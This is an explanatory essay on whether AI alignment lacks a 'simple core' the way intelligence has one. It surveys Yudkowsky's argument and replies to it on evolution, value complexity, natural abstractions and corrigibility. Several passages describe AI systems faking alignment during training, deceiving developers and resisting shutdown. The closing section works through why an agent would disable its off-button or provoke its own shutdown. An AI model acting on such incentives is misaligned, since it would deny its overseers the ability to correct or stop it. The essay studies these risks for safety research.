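# Whether alignment lacks a simple core the way general intelligence has one

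## What does Yudkowsky's claim say, and what is the argument for it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour their makers, or humanity at large, would accept, even when those systems are very capable. Researchers usually distinguish it from capabilities, which are what a system can do regardless of its goals. They have long disagreed about which of the two will hold up better as systems grow stronger and meet situations unlike any in their training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that systems will remain capable under these conditions but will not remain aligned. One of his reasons is that alignment lacks the kind of simple core that general intelligence has.

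He gave that reason in 2022, as item 22 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The work is a list of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least a human's broad problem-solving ability) will kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods.

The item relies on a few background ideas. Developers do not write a modern AI system's abilities by hand. They build a large neural network and train it with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, a measure of the error in its outputs. This produces parameters that score well, but nobody chooses the network's inner workings. A network generalises when it keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. Yudkowsky also expects his readers to accept that a system of almost any intelligence could pursue almost any goal ("orthogonality"),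 and that a few steps help with almost every goal ("instrumental convergence"). Staying in existence is the standard example, because a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone has switched it off.

### What item 22 asserts

Yudkowsky claims that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. He says this is why general intelligence exists, rather than only a collection of unrelated special-purpose tricks, and why humans could walk on the Moon. He says there is "no analogous truth about there being a simple core of alignment", and especially not a core that gradient descent would find more easily than natural selection could have found the desire for inclusive reproductive fitness in our ancestors. (Inclusive fitness is, roughly, how well a creature spreads its genes, through its own offspring and its relatives'.) He concludes that capabilities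 generalise further than alignment once they generalise at all.

A "simple core" is a compact structure that explains why many different successes occur together and that training tends to find. In the list, Yudkowsky uses "alignment" in a fairly modest sense. He says in the preamble that he is not asking for exact human values, proofs, or an AI that can settle moral dilemmas. He would accept an AGI that could carry out one decisive superhuman engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The fact that nobody can write down the whole of human ethics therefore doesn't support item 22. Finding a simple core for something much cruder than human ethics, but good enough to leave survivors, would refute it.

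The phrase "no simple core" covers at least three different claims, and later evidence bears on them differently. On the description reading, no safe goal has a short description. On the attractor reading, nothing in training pulls a system towards a safe goal. Safe goals would then not be attractors, which many different training paths lead to and return to after small errors. On the search reading, which compares training with evolution, no safe goal is easier for gradient descent to find than "want reproductive fitness" was for natural selection.

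A biologist can state inclusive fitness in a sentence, yet natural selection did not make people want it, so a short description does not guarantee an attractor. An attractor can also be complicated to describe, as with the intricate camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

The preamble also suggests that Yudkowsky means more than the description reading. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, and guesses that with it people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to a change in neural network design. For decades most networks passed their signals through sigmoids, complicated S-shaped functions that carry the training signal poorly through many layers. Then researchers adopted the ReLU, which is just max(*x*, 0), and it worked much better. He thinks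 the situation is deadly because we have no such textbook for alignment and must get it right on the first attempt that matters. So he does not claim that alignment is impossible, or even that the eventual solution must be complicated. The description reading could still fit if the textbook contains simple *methods* for instilling a goal that is itself long. Even then, his claim depends mostly on the other two readings, that training will not arrive on its own at whatever the textbook describes. The complexity of value, the thesis that what humans want has no short direct description, is relevant mainly to the description reading.

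### Why intelligence would have a core and goals would not

The argument starts one item earlier, in item 21, where Yudkowsky says that questions like "what is the environment really like?" and "how do I find out?" have something like a single answer. When a system has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, the loss goes up, and gradient descent corrects the belief in a way that fits with everything else the system has learned. It corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs too. He sees no single answer for goals. There are unlimited possible goals, and a system could stably hold many of them after thinking them over. If a system's goal agrees with the loss on every training case but departs from it elsewhere, training produces no error that would correct the goal.

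A more recent essay written at Goodfire AI, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, illustrates the asymmetry with two examples. In the first, an AI learns from its training data a false rule that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. When it later uses the rule to model a suspension bridge, its model of the bridge is wrong, and it looks for the mistake because the mistake interferes with whatever it is trying to do. In the second, an AI has learned to value seeming nice and also, a little, making people dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but whether it gets rid of it depends on what it currently values, and no failed prediction will show it that the desire is a mistake. The essay also argues that sloppy training still teaches ability. If engineers accidentally swap a set of weather records for Spanish Wikipedia, they will get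 a model that is bad at weather but probably smarter than before. It is hard to think of a comparable mistake that would leave a model better aligned.

Nate Soares, then Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made the same argument in terms of attractors in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. Good reasoning is therefore an attractor, which systems reach from many starting points. But this attractor doesn't determine what a system optimises for, and no similarly strong attractor draws the system towards the goal its makers prefer.

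Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company whose systems, trained in games and simulations, pursue goals stated in English, let designated characters remove them from play, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then comes what he calls the sharp left turn, when a system starts to work really well in domains far beyond its training. The training against wishful thinking survives the turn, because wishful thinking makes for bad plans whatever the goal. The training to accept shutdown falls apart, because for nearly any goal it pays to stay switched on. (Items 23 and 24 of Yudkowsky's list make this same point about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down.)

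A formula makes the free parameter easier to see. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that picks its action at step *k* as follows:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. Each *q* is a program that, run on a universal computer *U* and fed the agent's actions, would output exactly those observations and rewards, so it is a guess at what world the agent is in. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit halves its weight. The rightmost sum is the belief-forming part, and the alternating maxima and sums are the planning part. Together they describe in a single line an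 agent that learns any computable environment and plans in it as well as possible.

The goal is in the square brackets. The reward there is an input that arrives with the observations, and the formula doesn't specify what earns it. One could replace the bracket with the number of paperclips in the world, or the number of people in good health, and leave every other symbol unchanged. AIXI is only an illustration, since no machine can compute it and gradient descent didn't produce it. Its difference from real systems also leaves the argument open to objection. *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), by the AI researcher Ramana Kumar, collects arguments on both sides of item 21. The first argument against it is that ideal intelligence is out of reach, and the kinds that computers can run may not divide neatly into a goal and an ability to pursue it. If they don't, it is wrong to describe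 the goal as a "free parameter".

### From "any goal fits" to "training will miss the right one"

Even if this picture is correct, it shows only that the core of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, not that training will produce a bad one. Similarly, the fact that a thermostat works at whatever temperature its owner chooses doesn't imply that the room will be too cold. The argument needs a further premise about how training determines the goal.

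Yudkowsky argues for the claim in other items of the list. He says that training acts on outward behaviour, and that nobody knows a general way to put a particular goal inside a system or to check that it is there. Human ratings are only a measurable stand-in for what people want, so training can reward behaviour that merely looks right. Raters also make systematic errors, and a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns those errors too.

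The reply on Kumar's list is that developers also train on preference data, human judgements of which outputs are better, and that the resulting loss penalises bad behaviour as steadily as other losses penalise bad predictions. A commenter answered that the correction comes from the loss, which does not capture what people want. Both sides now agree that something corrects goals, but they disagree about how well people can direct that correction. This is a weaker position for the pessimist than "reality never corrects a goal", though still a serious one.

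Gradient descent tends to find simpler functions rather than drawing at random from all the goals that fit the training data, so the number of bad goals that would fit proves little. The Goodfire essay accepts this tendency but argues that it favours the wrong thing, because a truly well-meaning system would not score best. Such a system might spend effort wondering whether ten million calculus problems are the best use of its time, and would lose out to one that just does the problems. This account of training is plausible, but the essay offers no experiment to support it. The missing premise is empirical, and Yudkowsky asserts it in item 22 without arguing for it.

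### The evidence from human evolution

The limited evidence available in 2022 came mostly from our own species. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection optimised hominids very strictly for one thing, inclusive fitness. Their abilities then generalised as far as Moon landings, but their desires stopped tracking inclusive fitness. Soares adds that apes could not have eaten or mated out of concern for their fitness, since they could not reason about it, and that humans still don't, even though they can reason about it. Humans invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and have them calculate fitness instead.

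This is direct evidence for the search reading, though from a single case. The target had a short description and the optimisation was long and consistent, but the desire for the target never appeared. Yudkowsky knows this is a single case and relies on it because he knows of no other in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. He adds that the break came late, with a very fast burst of new technology that included contraception. This was after the start of farming, which he places some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year run.

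Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding would be a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding continuously, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He also disputes the argument's assumption that developers would train a weak system and then transfer its good behaviour in one step to a vastly stronger one. Developers keep training as ability rises, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would change this.

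Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and the breeding case is a thought experiment. He also grants that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, and that at some level of capability a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to score well in training, if only to preserve its influence. He thereby concedes most of the missing premise for very capable systems. He rejects Yudkowsky's confidence and the idea that nobody can learn anything useful about alignment before the dangerous moment.

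Quintin Pope made a more thorough objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a person's learning process, and hardly at all on what the person then learns. Most of what people learn dies with them, and their children start afresh. A modern human who likes ice cream is therefore a new learner with new training data, rather than a system that was trained on the savannah and then misbehaved in a modern environment. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that hold what the network has learned. Pope concludes that the human case has almost no bearing on whether a trained network will keep its goals in new situations.

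Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that this was too strong. A historical episode can still be evidence after it has been fully explained, he pointed out, and the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases. He is right about the general rule, but Pope's objection is more specific. Pope says the mechanism that explains the human case is absent from the AI case, and that does make the comparison much weaker evidence.

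Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, tried to repair the analogy in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons, and replaces it with a fictional designer. Ev, a demigod, designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives it a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, aiming for people who reproduce well. She tests them in the Africa of the time, finds that they do, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. Ev has the same role as a programmer, so Pope's point about genomes no longer applies. She got the behaviour she wanted in the test environment without making reproduction an explicit goal, and this omission mattered more and more as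 people changed their surroundings.

It is less clear whether Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes notes that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans have not gone extinct, still mostly want children, and may one day settle the universe. He answers that Ev is fictional, so she has no definite goal to check this outcome against. The story therefore shows only that a designer who looked away for 100,000 years would be surprised, and item 22 needs much more than that.

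### The opposite thesis

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a conjecture made in passing in a technical paper, that a reward model (a network that scores another network's outputs) usually generalises better than the network it scores. He notes that reward models tend to be small, often a single layer on top of a large language model, and work without much training effort. He argues that judging is easier than doing, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. He adds that a judge can assume the worst when it is unsure and do little harm, whereas an agent trying to act in an uncertain world has no such easy fallback. He also argues that a model that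 learns about the world in general will learn human values with little extra training, because people write about them constantly.

Most of this is persuasive as an account of how a system judges outcomes, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what the system will aim at, and it can judge an outcome correctly without caring about it. Soares had anticipated this two years earlier, when he wrote that a language model's skill at moral questions is not much evidence either way. He also admitted that people who doubt his view now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. Millidge concedes part of the gap between judging and aiming. He says that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error, and that a reward model may have weak spots which a stronger network, trained directly against it, could find. There are also early results on what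 systems aim at. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about aligned AI and found that the effect of this training faded as the tests moved away from the training material.

Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different kind of AI, and that the kinds differ in how closely people supervise them. People can have firm opinions about things nobody knows how to do yet. Byrnes, for example, opposes making a super-plague, though he has no idea how to make one. So if humans review each step, their preferences can guide an AI well past its present abilities, and Millidge's thesis holds. The other kind of AI runs a loop by itself, generating ideas, selecting the coherent ones, and building on them without end, as human science does. Each turn of the loop brings options and concepts that its training never covered, so the AI keeps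 changing its own situation. Experiment and consistency keep correcting its beliefs, but nothing similar keeps correcting its goals.

When Byrnes first published the review, he wrote that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date. AI systems have since settled some of these conjectures. But mathematics was always the easy case for his argument, because software can check a proof. He worries about fields like military strategy and moral philosophy, where no software can check the work.

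Yudkowsky doubts that close supervision will last, because an AI that must wait for human approval at every step is worth less than one that doesn't. He takes more seriously the hope that engineers will do what Ev could not, by finding the concept they want inside a trained system and making it the system's explicit goal. He says this plan is "not completely certain to cause human extinction". It would have to survive an unlimited number of turns of the loop without anyone correcting it, which has no precedent, human or otherwise. He leans pessimistic, "although who knows".

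## Are human values too complex to be a core, and could a model learn them anyway?

Engineers can make a trained system pursue a concept they find inside it only if the system has learned that concept. Yudkowsky had argued long before 2022 that they could not just write human values down instead. The fullest statement of that thesis is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page he wrote for an online encyclopedia and last edited in 2016. Its section "Lack of a central core" contrasts values with truth-finding, much as item 22 does. Truth-finding might need only two principles, to prefer simpler hypotheses and to prefer those that match the evidence. Morality has many independent parts, so an AI that acts well on problems A, B and C may act badly on D.

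### What the thesis rules out

Yudkowsky summarizes his view as "there's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". He means "simple" in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million zeros are simple in this sense, and a million coin flips almost certainly aren't. He claims that any program directly stating what an AI should want must be long if a powerful AI acting on it is to produce acceptable results.

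His main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Attempts to reduce one of these values to another tend to fail under strong optimisation. A weak happiness-maximiser might promote freedom, since a little more freedom may make someone happier, but a powerful one would find a more effective way to increase happiness, such as creating an enormous number of brains set to maximum happiness.

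Yudkowsky also has a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Arbital puts the share that will compress to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024, which is a correct but very loose bound. Ten bytes are eighty bits, so the share is about 1 in 2^80. This is a weak argument about values, though, because evolution and culture produced them and may have left regularities that a random string would lack. Yudkowsky grants that he has no general proof that every proposed simplification must fail. I think most of the support for his view comes from Frankena's list.

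The complexity of human values is dangerous if, as some argue, value is also fragile. If describing those values took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 percent of it. For example, the missing bytes might contain the requirement that someone be conscious to experience the good life the AI arranges.

When a reader asked what "non-meta" meant, Yudkowsky said he wanted to set aside solutions that add a level of indirection. For example, an AI could ask people about ambiguous cases, model what its user means by an instruction, or aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. None of these goals needs to contain a list of what people value, and the thesis leaves open whether a short goal of this kind would work. Another Arbital page, which the AI researcher Matthew Barnett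 quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), goes further and says that a rule for working out human values from evidence is plausibly much shorter than the values themselves. The page adds that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

The thesis therefore supports the description reading of item 22 only for goals that someone writes out in full. It also sets a stricter standard than item 22, since Yudkowsky's standard in that list is only that the AI leave survivors. He partly answers this by suggesting that even "paint all the cars pink" might be hard to specify if the AI must not go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

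### A short pointer to a complicated thing

A novel may run to a million characters, but a librarian can fetch it from a thirteen-digit number. Something similar may be true of values inside a trained model. Let *V* be human values and *M* a model that has learned to predict the world. Write *K*(*V*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *V*, and *K*(*V* | *M*) for the shortest program that does so with *M* to hand. Then, apart from a small overhead,

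$$K(V)\le K(M)+K(V\mid M)$$

The complexity of human values, *K*(*V*), can be huge while their complexity given a model's picture of the world, *K*(*V* | *M*), is tiny, provided that *M* already contains most of the information. Developers build *M* anyway because they train models to predict. A commenter on Barnett's essay observed that the complexity that matters for the resulting goal is its complexity given *M*. Gradient descent doesn't measure complexity in program bits, and its inductive biases determine which pointers to *V* within *M* are easy to learn. Even so, a large *K*(*V*) alone doesn't show that training can't produce good goals.

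### Why watching people is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without further assumptions, no amount of data about what people do would let an AI infer what they want. The paper assumes the AI already knows a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. The AI then has to split π into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits the data if *p*(*R*) = π.

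Consider a woman who says she wants to lose weight and eats cake every evening. All of these pairs fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| A biased human planner, *p* | Ordinary human wants, *R* | She wants to lose weight but gives in to cake |
| The reverse of that planner, −*p* | The opposite wants, −*R* | She wants the opposite of all that and reliably works against herself |
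| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do to settle such ties, doesn't help here. The reversed pair in the second row is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. For the last three rows, any pair that fits can be used to compute π, and a short fixed routine can then convert π into the degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to record details such as why an irrelevant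 number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture supported by an informal argument.

The mistake could be serious. If an AI doesn't know the true reward, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

To break the tie, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. It can't get these from observation. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random, but real mistakes are systematic. Assuming only that people do better than chance at getting what they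 want would rule out the reversed planners and the woman who wants nothing. It would leave the third row, where she eats cake because she truly wants it, and an AI can't dismiss that account without some idea of what counts as a mistake.

The theorem also covers everything people have written about their values, because writing is behaviour too. But a language model only has to predict how people talk about wants, temptations and mistakes, which reflects the assumptions they share. It doesn't have to recover a unique true reward from scratch. Someone must still assume that this talk is a good guide to what people value. That assumption is normative, but it is much easier to supply than a formal theory of human error.

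### Alignment by default

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how ordinary machine learning might get from prediction to good goals without special effort. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, starts with a molecule-level simulation of some people. The simulation contains their values, since it would predict everything they do, but nobody could use those values as a goal without first saying which pattern among the molecules represents them. He calls this the embedding of values in the model. He thinks specifying the embedding is the hard part, since any good enough predictor will contain the values somewhere.

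The same problem arises for trees. A molecular simulation of a forest has no part labelled "tree", but neural networks trained on pictures often have a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happens across many designs and datasets. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. A tree's height and kind make a difference to an observer across the field, but the exact positions of molecules in its bark make no predictable difference, because the motion of the air in between masks their effects. A system with limited memory that has to predict distant things will therefore tend to keep the summary and drop the rest, whatever its design.

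Human values look like a poor candidate for a simple core, because evolution assembled them from whatever drives happened to help. Wentworth replies that trees are biologically messy too. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

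The next stage is to train a system on data about what people want, which is only a proxy for their actual values. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the data is so noisy that human values fit it as well as the actual collection process does, a learner built on the predictive model can score well by using the simple embedding of values already in that model. It would then be using real human values as a proxy for the developers' proxy.

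This needs a narrow range of data quality. If the data is too poor, the system can't tell that human values are the relevant concept, and if it is too informative, the system can do better by modelling the raters. Wentworth says that this window may not exist. He expects most training objectives to fall outside it, and hopes that developers who try many and keep what seems to work might stumble into it. He gave the second stage a 10 to 20 percent chance, assuming the first succeeds:

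$$0.7\times0.1=0.07\qquad\qquad0.7\times0.2=0.14$$

His overall figure of about 10 percent lies between the two. He roughly halved it for the long run, because the aligned AI would have to find better ways to align its successors while nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself. Despite the optimistic title, he thought the plan would probably fail, mostly at the second stage, since models are likely to represent human values but unlikely to end up pursuing them.

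### Deception, and what exactly is natural

Wentworth most feared deception, which he thought could arise without a scheming machine. If developers keep the systems that appear to do what they want, they select for that appearance, and the proxy problem recurs in their own judgement. Another reader of the post argued that natural abstractions also make scheming more likely, because a system that understands its developers' goals can act them out during training while holding different ones.

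In a later review of the post, Steven Byrnes liked the general idea. If a stranger who shares no language with you points at two power outlets in turn, you will guess that they mean "power outlets" rather than "places to keep a screwdriver away from". An AI with similar concepts could learn from equally few examples. But Byrnes thought "human values" could mean either of two things, and neither was promising. It could mean the values an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, but these are so unfamiliar that Byrnes wouldn't recognise ten examples of them. Or it could mean what people mean when they use the words, which is easy for a model to learn but contradictory. He expects that an AI maximising this would produce many public displays of virtue and few real improvements. He thought 10 percent was much too high.

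Wentworth largely agreed about the concept. In his replies, he said he was confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields. He was much less confident that the values themselves are, since cultures disagree about values far more than about what a tree is. He said nearly everyone he had discussed the post with had missed this distinction. The mistake is understandable, because the post's 70 percent is for an embedding of "human values". If the figure holds only for the inputs, the product above is too high.

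The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy offered a version of the argument that survives this. An AI sees many observations but only occasional labels telling it what is good. It would need many labels to learn a complicated rule from scratch, but a few may be enough if the rule is short when expressed in concepts it has already learned from the observations. This can work even if values aren't a natural abstraction, as long as they are fairly easy to express in terms of things that are. Kosoy was confident that someone could make the argument rigorous, but she didn't think the number of labels could fall to zero. The labels that are still needed can mislead the AI in the same ways labels usually can.

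### The disagreement in 2024

Four years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for a single difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction and expects an AI to think in concepts so foreign that human ones can't be reliably translated into them. Translations of instructions, values and even the idea of a human being would then fail under strong optimisation, though corrigibility might survive if it is a natural enough concept. Wentworth thought a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right about natural abstraction.

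Yudkowsky's answer was more moderate than that guess. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions, and a much worse one for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept because how easy a proof is depends partly on the reader, and an AI that has nothing like human effort may have no such category. He called corrigibility and human values "heavily reflective". A commenter elaborated that people care a great deal about their own experiences and about control over their own futures, while a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the world needs hardly any concept of itself.

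Other readers were unconvinced, and I think their argument is stronger here. An AI can model a human's inner workings without sharing them. Someone studying an alien species could learn what its members find easy or appealing without feeling the same way. And a system that predicts people well would benefit from tracking their goals, since treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. One commenter who made this argument added that it gives little reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble the ones it tracks.

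Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can robustly give an AI a goal its builders choose, even if a compact translation of the right concept exists inside the AI. He guessed that this doubt was the larger source of disagreement, but Wentworth replied that they probably agreed about it. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to work either. He hopes other techniques will, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. They still disagree about whether human concepts will be available inside an AI.

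### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A year earlier, Barnett had asked what models know, separating two tasks that MIRI had called difficult. The first is to get an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and the second is to make an AI care about maximising it. He argued that by 2023 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and usually get a sensible answer. A superintelligence that knew the answer but lied or stayed silent would not have provided such a function. His argument is easy to misread, and he later apologised for careless wording. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

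The record partly supports him. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, while it was still behind humans at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

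Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He argued that getting something into an AI's preferences is a different problem from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that the complexity of value matters because it makes shaping the preferences harder. He made the same point in a 2024 note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his parable about a device that grants wishes too literally. He considered language models a small piece of good news, and the rise of deep learning very bad news because the systems it produces are so opaque.

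A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* restated Barnett's case in terms of description length, and Barnett accepted the summary. Complexity was supposed to make human values a small target, but a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what's good", now points roughly at them. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks its context, while a language model can be part of the AI itself.

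I think Barnett is right that specifying values has turned out to be easier than MIRI's writing suggested. The telephone objection is still a good one, because a short pointer is only as useful as what it points to. A model's moral judgement may match an ordinary person's on ordinary questions and still have errors that a far more capable optimiser would find when searching for outcomes the model approves of. Barnett thinks human-level judgement is a fair standard, but Yudkowsky says no sane plan would put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence.

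In practice, predicting values is harder to distinguish from having them than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. When a model trained to be helpful behaves helpfully, it is unclear what would show that it only predicts helpfulness. One participant in the discussion asked what anyone knows about the inner workings of these systems that would justify such a claim, and nobody produced an agreed test. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that existing models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether far more powerful ones would still care when the situation changed and the pressure to optimise increased.

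The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since argued that knowing human values and caring about them are loosely linked. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that today's models learn what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early, from enormous amounts of human writing. He grants that a system can know what these words mean without caring about them. But later training can build motives on these concepts, which makes human-like motives more likely. Natural selection could not work this way, because our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness.

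This is a serious objection to the search reading, which treats the human case as a guide to how hard good goals are to find, but it doesn't settle where training will lead. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if anyone really understood them, and he accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued hard enough, would leave a world with almost nothing of value. People also write about flattery and approval as well as honesty, so a model learns the concept of "what the raters will like" just as early, and human ratings fit that concept at least as well.

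## Could accepting correction be a simpler core than human values?

An AI that let people fix its mistakes would not need to share all their values from the start. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records something like this idea. Eight members of the team rated Yudkowsky's arguments, and item 22, which claims that alignment lacks a simple core, was among those that divided them most. One respondent mostly agreed with it but thought "help this agent" seemed a fairly simple core. Another thought there might be a system that has alignment as an attractor. Some of the eight rated one-line summaries rather than Yudkowsky's own text, so the survey is a rough record of opinion in 2022. About a year later, the person who ran it guessed that the ratings still held, or had moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, but had not repeated the survey.

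The property these respondents were trying to describe is usually called corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists its minimum requirements. A corrigible AI lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new AI it builds is corrigible too. This is far shorter than a list of everything people value, and corrigibility would let developers try again if they got the values wrong at first. It could also meet the modest standard in the preamble to Yudkowsky's list, which is only that there be survivors.

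### Why Yudkowsky thinks it won't work

In item 24 of his list, Yudkowsky divides alignment into two projects. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. He thinks this is much too complicated for a first attempt. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what we want but somehow doesn't take over. He considers this less hopeless, but still unworkable.

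Yudkowsky's reason, in item 23, is that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", so almost any AI that chooses actions for their results (a "consequentialist") has a motive to avoid shutdown. He compares training such an AI to accept shutdown with teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic. The system might give that answer throughout training, but everything else it knows about addition implies 444, so the lesson will probably fail on unfamiliar problems.

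If this is right, corrigibility is in one way harder to instil than an ordinary goal. According to the free-parameter argument, the core of intelligence is equally compatible with making paperclips and keeping people healthy. But it tends to make a system resist being switched off, which a corrigible system would have to allow.

The DeepMind team mostly agreed with item 23 and mostly disagreed with item 24. One respondent agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning but did not accept that every AI tends towards *pure* consequentialism. Much of the later debate is about that distinction.

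### The shutdown button

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button first. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it disables the button, so it will disable the button unless doing so lowers its reward by more than 0.1.

The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for shutting down. With a payment of *s*, leaving the button alone is worth

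$$0.9\times1+0.1\times s$$

When *s* is 1, this comes to 1, and the agent has no reason to touch the button. When *s* is 2, it comes to 1.1, but the agent could get 2 by making sure that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent will give up some utility to make shutdown less likely if shutdown is worth too little to it, and to make shutdown more likely if it is worth too much. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

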